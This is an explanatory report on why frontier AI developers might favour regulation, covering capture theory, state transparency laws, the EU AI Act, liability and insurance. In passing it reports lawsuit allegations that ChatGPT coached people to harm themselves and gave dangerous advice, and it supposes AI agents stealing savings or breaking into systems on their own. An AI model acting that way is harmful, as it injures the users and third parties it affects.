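# Liability and regulatory predictability as reasons frontier AI developers might favour regulation

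## The companies, the laws they face and the main terms

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models have asked for new regulation, which companies in most industries resist because it costs money and limits what managers may do. In 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, advocated government licensing of powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote its own transparency proposal and offered it to legislators as a template. In 2026 both companies supported an Illinois bill that requires them to hire outside auditors every year, the Daily Herald reported.

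Frontier AI developers do not support all regulation. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The industry pushed back heavily, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The question is therefore why developers support some rules and oppose others.

Observers offer five explanations for why frontier AI developers might favour regulation. It may protect them from competitors, limit what they owe when their products do harm, or give them rules stable enough to plan around. Their leaders may be afraid of the technology and unwilling to slow down unless their rivals must too. Or the companies may accept a mild law now to head off a harsh one later. Several of these can be true of the same company at once, which is one reason the argument about motives has gone on so long.

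### The developers and the vocabulary

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws define the group by computing power, training cost or revenue. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Google, Meta and Microsoft also have large older businesses to protect, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from their models, so these companies can view the same law quite differently.

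*Liability* is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, usually enforced by a lawsuit after the harm. Under *negligence*, the most common form, the defendant pays only if they failed to take reasonable care. A supermarket that leaves spilled milk on the floor all afternoon will probably owe money to a customer who slips on it, but it probably won't if the customer slips a minute after the spill, while staff are already fetching a mop. Under *strict liability*, the defendant pays even if they took reasonable care, so someone who keeps a tiger pays for a mauling however secure the cage was. A careful AI developer can therefore hope to owe nothing under negligence, whereas under strict liability care helps only by making harm less likely.

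Legislatures can reduce liability. A *liability shield* bars or limits claims against a company, often on stated conditions. A *compliance defence* protects a company, wholly or partly, from being sued if it has obeyed a regulation. Suppose a landlord fits a stair rail at the height the building code requires, and a tenant falls over it. A full compliance defence would defeat the tenant's suit. Under ordinary American negligence law, obeying the code counts in the landlord's favour, but a jury may still decide that a careful landlord would have fitted a higher rail.

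*Preemption* means that federal law overrides state law. For example, federal law sets the requirements for the nutrition label on a box of cereal, and no state may require a different one. Depending on its wording, a preemption clause may displace state regulations, lawsuits under state law, or both.

*Regulatory predictability* is how well a company can foresee which rules will apply to it, what they require and how officials will enforce them. It is different from leniency. A speed limit of 20 miles an hour is strict but predictable, while a rule to "drive at a reasonable speed" may be lenient but leave drivers unsure what speed is allowed.

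Critics of the companies use two further terms. *Regulatory capture* means that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests over the public's. *Raising rivals' costs* means gaining an advantage by making competitors' costs rise more than one's own, so a company can profit even from a rule that is expensive for it.

### Control before harm and control after harm

A government can try to prevent a dangerous product from hurting anyone by setting rules for how companies make it, requiring tests, or forbidding its sale without approval, as it does with new medicines. Every company then bears the cost of complying, including those that would never have harmed anybody.

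Control after harm leaves the company free to act but makes it pay if someone gets hurt and wins in court. The threat of having to pay is supposed to make the company take precautions without an official telling it how. A company that faces a 1% annual chance of an accident costing it $100 million should be willing to spend up to $1 million a year to remove that chance.

The reasoning fails when the harm exceeds what the company and its insurers can pay, when victims cannot trace the harm to its source, or when executives do not believe the accident will happen. All three are real concerns for the harms that frontier AI laws address. California, New York and Illinois each define a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

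A weakness of regulating AI before harm occurs is that officials must know what to require. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), uses this weakness to argue for starting with mandated disclosure, since AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Laws that mandate disclosure, called *transparency laws*, require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but don't set a safety standard for the model.

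In practice the two forms of control depend on each other. Illinois will require audits by an *independent evaluator*, an outside organisation that assesses a developer's models and safety practices, but the developer will choose and pay its own auditor. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, predicts that auditors will therefore compete to be undemanding. Bullock argues that only the possibility of a later lawsuit, itself uncertain, would discourage a developer from hiring an auditor that approves its practices without scrutiny. If Bullock is right, a law that kept the audits but abolished the lawsuits would also weaken the audits.

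### The law as of December 2026

Frontier developers have always been subject to general law. Tort law, which covers compensation for injuries and is mostly state law made by judges, applies to them as it does to other businesses, and plaintiffs have already brought cases. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general enforce consumer-protection statutes, which forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. None of this law was written with AI in mind, so nobody can be sure how courts will apply it to a model that gives dangerous advice or breaks into a computer system on its own.

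Three states have added transparency laws. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation). The framework must describe how the company tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the risks it finds, and how it protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and they must not retaliate against safety staff who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

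New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires nearly the same framework and reports, but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It also sets up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, to run the scheme.

Illinois passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, with the 72-hour deadline and the same penalties as New York. It also introduces an annual audit. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, must get access to unredacted documents, and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the framework and disclosure requirements. CSIS notes that legislators included outside evaluation in earlier versions of both the California and New York bills but later removed it.

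Most of this is not yet in force. California's law took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Most of the Illinois law takes effect the same day, but its framework and audit duties don't start until January 2028, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), another law firm's publication. A developer that backed the Illinois audit requirement in 2026 would not have to comply with it for another year and a half.

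None of the three laws sets a level of safety that a model must reach. They mainly bind a developer to its own published promises, and vague promises are easier to keep than precise ones. According to Bullock, xAI, for example, complies in California with a barebones framework that describes its risk mitigation in cursory terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand more.

The three laws also leave existing liability unchanged. Each provides that its duties add to those under other law and do not limit existing rights or remedies, so none contains a liability shield or a compliance defence against injury claims. The laws do not give injured people a new route to court either. The New York and Illinois laws rule out private suits for violations, and in California only the attorney general can collect the penalties. A developer can satisfy some of the state duties (in Illinois, potentially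 all of them) by meeting an equivalent federal standard that the state has designated. This protects it from a charge of breaking the state's AI law, but not from a claim by someone the model has harmed.

Lawsuits expose a large developer to much larger losses than the statutory penalties do. The top penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for the companies that face it, since they all have annual revenues above $500 million. The same statutes set the property-damage threshold for a catastrophe at $1 billion, a thousand times that penalty.

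The European Union's AI Act, enacted in 2024, goes further. It requires every provider of a general-purpose model to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers must also keep technical documentation and inform the businesses that build on the model, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no "systemic risk". Providers of models that do pose such a risk, open-source or not, must also test them, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. CSIS judges that the European regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict or withdraw it from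 the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of $20 billion could therefore be fined up to $600 million.

The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on frontier AI, only a series of sometimes inconsistent executive actions. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot create that standard by itself, because overriding state law wholesale takes an act of Congress. The administration's attitude shifted after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Officials considered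 mandatory review before release and settled in June on a voluntary programme. On 12 June the government also used export-control powers to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to a related model, Fable 5. Bullock writes that in practice this meant withdrawing the model from the public altogether, and that the company got no due process.

Congress has moved more slowly. Two House members circulated a draft federal framework in 2026, but by September *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) judged that only one AI measure, a weak one on electricity costs, had a plausible chance of passing before the midterm elections. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before, but without a quick way to do it. The Democrats then won both chambers. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, Klaassen and Klonick,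 2026) expects the mix of state laws to continue and considers a federal standard possible.

### A rule and its alternative

When a developer decides whether to support a bill, it compares the bill with what it expects to face otherwise. That may be no regulation at all, but it may also be lawsuits, fifty state laws or a sudden order from the executive branch.

A developer's forecast of what will happen without a law can determine whether it should support the law, even if its values and the law's text stay the same. In an example with invented numbers, a proposed law would cost a developer $30 million a year. Without the law, the company sees a 60% chance that nothing happens, a 30% chance of conflicting state laws that cost it $60 million, and a 10% chance of an emergency order that costs it $500 million. The expected cost of going without the law is 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × 500, or $68 million,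 which is more than the law would cost, so the company should support it. If the chances are instead 90%, 9% and 1%, the expected cost falls to about $10 million, and the company should oppose the law.

The comparison covers only what the law would change. Injury lawsuits remain possible with or without the three state laws, so they do not affect the comparison. Supporting SB 315 therefore did not free a developer from these lawsuits. But a federal law with broad preemption and a liability shield could remove both the state rules and the lawsuits.

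Some of the alternatives have already happened, while others are only forecast. The executive branch has acted suddenly once, with the export-control directive of June 2026 that affected Anthropic. The "50 discordant State" regimes that the December 2025 order warned of are still a forecast, and a company that wants federal preemption has reason to make that forecast sound alarming. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", but for frontier safety it so far consists of three laws that share most of their wording, two of which are not yet in effect. Those laws may also have influence outside the three states, which Illinois lawmakers say make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026, Capitol News Illinois).

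## Protection from competitors as a motive

People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture usually mean that the companies want rules that keep newcomers out or cost rivals more than they cost the companies themselves. Decades ago, economists used cases such as airlines, trucking and Sunday liquor sales to explain how businesses can profit from such rules.

### Why an industry would want regulation

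George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits from it more than anyone else does. He allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey, but thought them rare. People now routinely associate the article with the phrase "regulatory capture", although it never appears there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in a chapter on the article.

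Stigler's argument starts from the government's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry with political influence could use that power to get cash, but a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. Stigler therefore expected such industries to ask the government to keep newcomers out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business, had not admitted any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Interstate trucking companies also needed a federal licence. Their number fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 16,000 in 1959, although the freight they carried grew immensely and thousands of firms kept applying.

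Stigler's example of truck weights comes closer to a safety rule. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, with good public reason, because heavy trucks damage roads. But Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station and 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway, although the damage to the road was the same in either case. Stigler found that states allowed heavier trucks where railways hauled freight over longer distances, and so faced less competition from trucks, and also where the roads were better. The railways' interest and the public's interest both seem to have shaped the limits.

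Voters put up with such rules because each of them loses so little. Stigler estimated that the quotas on imported oil cost $5 billion a year or more in higher prices. Because that cost was spread over the whole country, no single driver had a reason to study oil policy, though the refiners had a strong one.

Stigler's famous claim is probably too strong. An essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, calls it an overclaim, and some of his evidence was weak. In one test, Stigler examined whether occupations with more members, or more members in big cities, obtained licensing laws sooner. Across 11 occupations, more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and he wrote that the results were "not robust".

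Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, later offered a softer version of Stigler's theory, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises. Even a rule that makes people safer can favour large companies. Meeting the requirement to prove that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established drug company can afford it far more easily than a small one. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, and their costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. Peltzman's version suits AI better than Stigler's, because a critic who adopts it can accept that a safety law works and still object to its effect on competition.

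### How a costly rule can pay for itself

Stigler's airlines gained because the government kept new airlines out. A company can also gain from a rule that excludes nobody, as Salop and Scheffman (1983) showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. In their model, one dominant firm competes with a fringe of small firms. Each small firm produces until the next unit would cost more than it sells for, and the dominant firm serves the remaining customers. If a rule raises the small firms' cost of producing each unit, they supply less at any given price. That leaves more customers for the dominant firm, which can then charge more without selling less.

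The rule has usually raised the dominant firm's costs too, but the firm still gains if the price it can charge at its present output rises by more than its average cost.

In a hypothetical example, a firm sells 100 million units a year, and a new rule adds 20 cents to its average cost per unit and $1 to its rivals'. If the market price rises by 60 cents, the firm gains 40 cents a unit, or $40 million a year. But if customers can easily switch to a different kind of product, the price might rise by only 10 cents, and the firm would lose $10 million a year. A company that wants to profit this way therefore has to consider how easily its customers could switch, as well as how much the rule would raise its rivals' costs.

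Salop and Scheffman thought raising a rival's costs was a better strategy than a price war. A price war costs the dominant firm money from the first day and pays off only if the rival eventually leaves, whereas raising the rival's costs pays off at once, even if the rival stays. They list product standards and other government regulations among the possible means, and note that a mandatory standard might shut rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

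For AI, the argument is usually based on fixed costs. Lawyers, safety reports and audits cost roughly the same however much a company sells. If they cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 20% for one that takes in $100 million. The large company could recover the money by raising its prices by 0.1%, while the small one might have no profit left.

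The percentages alone do not satisfy Salop and Scheffman's condition, because their model concerned variable costs, as *Raising rivals fixed costs*, a later study of the theory, notes. A fixed cost doesn't make the next sale more expensive to serve, so a small company that pays it and survives has no reason to change its prices. The market price then stays the same, and the large company has lost $20 million. It gains only if the fixed cost drives the small company out or stops the next one from starting. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) makes the same point about entrants, which look at their average costs when they decide whether to enter. The fixed-cost argument is therefore largely about start-ups that do not yet exist, which makes it hard to check, since nobody can count the companies that a law deterred.

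How much compliance costs deter newcomers depends on their other costs. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, found that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one or a few companies can serve it more cheaply than many. This is because training a model is expensive, while serving another customer costs very little. If a newcomer must spend $1 billion on training anyway, $20 million in compliance costs adds only 2%, which will rarely determine whether it enters the market. Behind the frontier, where models are cheaper to train and Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition, the same $20 million could keep a company out. The case for a protectionist motive is therefore stronger when a law also covers models behind the frontier.

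A fixed charge also gives a company no advantage over a rival of similar size. If OpenAI and Google each had to pay $20 million, OpenAI would gain nothing on Google, which could also spread the charge over its large, older business.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976, the economist Bruce Yandle, later executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, began working for a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics and earn the gratitude of business, but industry representatives did not always object to costly rules. Some feared the council would succeed in getting rid of those rules.

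Yandle illustrates his explanation in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) with the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close for the day. Regulators are content because the rule is easy to administer. The two groups need not coordinate, and the Baptists are sincere.

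The story of the bootleggers and Baptists explains how an industry gets what it wants when the public is paying attention, which Stigler's theory doesn't explain well. A legislator can't easily defend a law whose only purpose is to enrich bootleggers, but the Baptists provide a respectable reason to vote for it.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has applied the story of the Baptists and bootleggers to AI. It casts AI safety campaigners, many of them "undoubtedly sincere", as the Baptists and established developers as the bootleggers. It grants that people inside the industry may share the campaigners' fears, but argues that the result is the same because the costs of the rules fall hardest on smaller firms and new entrants. This concession makes the argument harder to dismiss, but if honest and dishonest developers would support the same law, their support cannot be used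 to tell them apart.

### The case against the AI companies

The critics most often cite Sam Altman's testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, appeared alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and the psychologist Gary Marcus (transcript in Hendrix, 2023). When a senator asked what rules he would make, Altman said he would start with a federal body that issued licences for AI projects beyond a set level of capability and could revoke them (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, 2023). He also wanted developers to test models before releasing them. He gave safety as his reason, saying that government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful models" (DW, *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*).

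Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro, writing for Econlib, a free-market economics site, see licensing only as a barrier to entry. They argue that the cost of computing power already makes entry difficult and that a licence would make it virtually impossible, so OpenAI could keep its profits high without continuing to improve its product.

Crombie and Nicastro are right to focus on licensing, which comes closer to the airline regulation Stigler described than any other rule that developers have proposed. A newcomer that can pay for compliance still cannot lawfully operate without a licence, and the agency that grants licences may listen most to the companies it already knows. A capability threshold would spare small developers at first, but Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that AI improves so fast that a threshold marking today's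 frontier will later catch smaller firms that may be unable to comply. However, Crombie and Nicastro have no evidence of Altman's reasons. They infer his motive from the benefit to OpenAI and from its need to pay investors.

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. The state laws that passed do not fit this accusation well, because the $500 million revenue threshold spares start-ups the main burden. This may be consistent with Stigler's observation that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. He noted that under the oil quotas the smallest refiners received three times as large a share of their needs as the biggest did.

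Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute puts more weight on who drafts the rules. *The political economy of artificial intelligence* reports his view that established AI companies often help write the regulation they benefit from. Legislators are anxious about AI and lack expertise, so they turn to the companies they mean to regulate. Anthropic's template for transparency laws fits Thierer's description. But it would be hard to write a competent law on frontier models without consulting anyone who builds them, so the companies' involvement is only a reason to read the text closely.

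The think tank's article adds a reason why developers might want protection now. It cites research finding that five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, with about ten more close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. Companies facing that much competition have profits to defend. But much of the competition comes from other large companies, which compliance costs would hardly affect.

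Thomas Metcalf gives the broadest warning in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), arguing that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture and setting out the harms that captured safety rules could do. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, picks out three of Metcalf's reasons: AI changes quickly, developers know far more about their models than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials in this position must rely on the industry for information and may not notice when it is slanted.

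All three conditions hold, and the second is especially troubling, because a regulator who can't judge which precautions are necessary also can't judge which ones merely happen to be easy for the largest company. Metcalf's argument gives a reason to expect capture in this field more than in others, but it doesn't show that any particular law was captured. Dickinson takes the worry further and would rely mostly on general law, such as negligence law. But one could also accept Metcalf's whole argument and conclude that governments should hire more experts.

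### The stakes for open-weight developers

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. A safety rule that would only be expensive for a closed developer could destroy the business model of some open-weight developers. Ball explains that an open-weight developer often cannot monitor how people use its model, and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will last, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, frequently with very little computing power. A law that demanded monitoring and permanent safeguards would therefore force an open-weight developer to stop publishing its weights, while a closed developer would hire more engineers to comply.

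Salop and Scheffman's condition is easiest to meet with a rule that takes free models off the market. Free models limit what closed developers can charge, because a customer who thinks the price is too high can download a free model instead, and such a rule would remove that limit. A closed developer that wanted to use safety law to make money would do better to pursue this kind of rule than a $20 million audit requirement that its open-weight rivals could also meet.

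Even then, the plan would work only where the law applied. The R Street Institute cites R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as evidence that newcomers can still challenge the leaders. Congress could forbid American businesses to use such models, but it could not recall existing copies, and it has no authority over what a company publishes in China.

Motives are hard to infer because the safety case for restricting open weights also rests on the fact that anyone can strip out the safeguards. A model that can help with a cyberattack will then help whoever downloads it. Companies seeking protection from competitors and people worried about safety would therefore both support the restriction. Ball, who takes the danger seriously, judged in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risk, but he expected that this might change.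 The three state laws set no safety standard for models and do not address whether to restrict open weights.

### Why a benefit does not prove a motive

A restaurant with a clean kitchen gains customers when the city starts to publish hygiene scores. Its owner may have campaigned for the scores to attract those customers, because a relative once got food poisoning, or for both reasons. The restaurant gains customers in every case, so we can't infer the owner's motive from the gain.

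Writing about their own theory in 1984, Salop and his colleagues acknowledged that a regulation can benefit consumers while also raising some producers' profits, and that there was little decisive evidence for profit-seeking as the sole explanation of safety and environmental rules. They offered a test that can rule out profit-seeking as an explanation but cannot confirm it. If a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring in extra profit, the wish for such profit does not explain it.

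Altman's proposed licence remains suspect on this test because it could clearly keep competitors out. The state transparency laws are much less suspect. Start-ups escape the main duties, and large rivals face about the same compliance costs as the developer that supports the law. A developer that already wrote detailed safety frameworks might have hoped to burden a less careful competitor, but xAI's barebones framework in California cannot have been much of a burden to produce. Anyone who still thinks developers support these laws to exclude competitors has to argue that they expect stricter rules, with a lower threshold, to follow. That may be true, but it cannot be established from the text of the current laws.

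If a rule passes that first test, its details can sometimes help distinguish between the motives. Bootleggers and Baptists both support closing bars on Sunday, but only the Baptists would also want more police to catch bootleggers. Likewise, a developer that sought only protection from competitors should oppose exemptions for small companies and any duty that burdens it most. A developer that feared the technology might accept both. It also helps to know what a company's leaders said before they had revenue to protect, and whether their views changed with their interests.

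### When opponents use the charge

Companies that want no regulation can benefit from calling a bill regulatory capture. Few voters would oppose a bill to save a large company the cost of a safety audit, but many would oppose one they think would help large companies crush small ones. A company can therefore attack a bill as a rival's plot without mentioning its own compliance costs. Some writers use the term "reverse regulatory capture" for cases where an industry avoids regulation by warning the public about industry influence.

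Claims about motive deserve the same scepticism whether they target developers or their critics. Sacks comes from venture capital, which invests in start-ups and profits when they face fewer rules. That doesn't refute the charge against Anthropic, just as Anthropic's profits don't refute its warnings about AI. Both kinds of accusation can be misused. A developer that really was seeking protection, for example, could dismiss every critic as a front for companies that dislike regulation. Whether a given rule would keep competitors out depends on its text and on the market, so accusations about motive can't settle the question.

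Critics who warn of "capture" also disagree about what a captured law would look like. Metcalf and the free-market critics mostly fear rules that are too burdensome for small companies. The 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* were mainly worried that the industry's influence would lead to weak rules or none. To protect start-ups, a legislator who heard only the first warning might remove a bill's most demanding requirements, which would give the largest developers the weak law that the experts feared.

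## Limiting liability as a motive

Regulation can benefit a company without giving it an advantage over competitors. If a law makes a developer spend $20 million a year on audits but frees it from lawsuits that would have cost $200 million, the developer is better off, even if all its rivals get the same bargain. Several critics of the AI industry suspect that frontier developers want this bargain more than protection from start-ups.

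### The claims against developers

Many of the recent claims target OpenAI. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued the company under their consumer-protection laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) describes Iowa's allegations that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. The states filed separately but share lawyers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that large passages of the complaints are identical. According to *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026), the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders that change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the models can be shown to be aligned with human values.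 Florida had sued in June. OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

Families have also sued. By 1 December, 33 coordinated lawsuits were pending against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One plaintiff is a father whose 15-year-old son died by suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, accuses OpenAI of negligence. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), the families are still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

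Two settlements suggest how much liability could cost AI developers. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to end a trial over teenagers' social media addiction and settle claims by nearly every state. That case concerned Facebook and Instagram, so it is only a rough guide to what a chatbot company might pay. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a copyright case and that its insurance did not cover the whole amount.

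The Federal Trade Commission also opened an inquiry in the summer of 2026 and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that each demand is 50 pages long and covers documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively". Anthropic told prospective investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force the company to change the design of its models.

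Protection from injury suits would not stop the FTC from bringing cases against a developer, and it might not stop the states, because the states' cases rest on consumer-protection statutes. To escape all of these claims, a developer would also need Congress to override the state statutes and narrow the FTC's powers.

An American statute could not protect a developer from claims in Europe, where the rules are about to become stricter. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but a court may presume either point if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers death,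 injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. The old directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from the same defect, and the revised one removes that option.

### What contracts and insurance leave uncovered

Companies usually limit their legal risks through contracts and insurance, without asking for a new law. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what that customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). A customer that pays $2 million a year and loses $100 million through a fault in the model could recover at most $2 million. The main exception is intellectual property claims against customers, which OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers promise to cover.

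But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If an AI agent steals a stranger's savings, the stranger has not agreed to any limit on damages. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), a law professor's defence of lawsuits as a way to govern AI, gives these third parties the most weight because they cannot protect themselves by switching to a safer supplier. A developer can limit its liability towards them only through a change in the law.

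Insurance does not fully cover developers' potential liability. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, a fifth of the $1.5 billion Anthropic paid in its copyright settlement. Insurers can cover 10,000 houses in different towns because the houses will not all burn down at once, but a defect in a widely used model could harm thousands of businesses at the same time. Insurers also know little about how their customers use AI, and they do not know what a typical claim costs. CSIS lists losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, over a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's settlement.

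Many insurers are therefore preparing to stop covering AI risks. More than 60 filed in 2026 to exclude AI from future policies, and by April state commissioners had approved over 80% of these requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover even if the allegation were unfounded. Other insurers may never use the exclusions, and AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to.

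The exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, but they also matter to the developers that sell to those businesses. A hospital that cannot insure against a model's mistakes may not buy the model, or may insist that the developer take on more of the risk. Developers might then want official standards because insurers need a way to tell careful users of AI from careless ones. For this reason, CSIS recommends licensing independent organisations to verify safety practices. A company could support that proposal without wanting any protection from lawsuits.

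In the share prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted by Zeballos-Roig, 2026, in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity to pay after a catastrophe (quoted by Nolan, 2026, in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that insurers might also lack the expertise.

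Companies list many remote dangers in their prospectuses because investors can sue over a risk the company failed to mention, so Anthropic's warning is not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Its point about insurance is credible, though, because insurers and brokers have said the same. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. A captive may pass some of the risk to outside insurers, but the company keeps the rest.

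### What a cap on liability would be worth

Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion in harm. The expected harm is 0.01 × $50 billion, or $500 million a year. If the developer has $30 billion in assets and no insurance, it can't pay more than $30 billion, so even if the victims always win in court, it expects to pay only 0.01 × $30 billion, or $300 million a year. The remaining $200 million of expected harm falls on victims and whoever helps them.

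A law that capped liability at $1 billion would reduce the developer's expected payment from $300 million to $10 million a year. The cap would therefore be worth $290 million a year to the developer, enough to justify accepting a good deal of regulation in exchange.

Even before any legislature acts, bankruptcy saves the developer $200 million, and it saves more as the disaster gets larger. The three disasters below each have an expected harm of $500 million a year.

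| Harm | Yearly chance | Expected payment without a cap | Expected payment with a $1 billion cap | Yearly value of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 10% | $500 million | $100 million | $400 million |
| $50 billion | 1% | $300 million | $10 million | $290 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.05% | $15 million | $0.5 million | $14.5 million |

A cap on liability would be least useful to a developer if its model killed millions of people, which is the kind of disaster that developers' leaders talk about most. Even without a cap, the survivors could not collect more than the company owned. A developer that lobbied for a cap would mainly be protecting itself against liability for harms it could survive, such as a cyberattack that costs its victims a few billion dollars.

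A $1 billion cap would not affect one family's lawsuit, because the claim would almost certainly be smaller. A developer worried about the San Francisco cases would need a law that made such claims harder to bring or to win.

### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified four considerations for deciding when a society should rely on lawsuits and when on safety rules. Lawsuits work better if companies know more than officials about the risks and the possible precautions. They also tend to cost less to administer, since courts act only after someone suffers harm, while regulators must supervise everyone. Rules work better if companies could not pay for all the harm they might do, or if they would often avoid being sued, for example because victims cannot tell who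 harmed them.

For frontier AI, the developers' superior knowledge is a reason to rely on lawsuits, but the size of the worst harms and the difficulty of tracing them are reasons to rely on rules.

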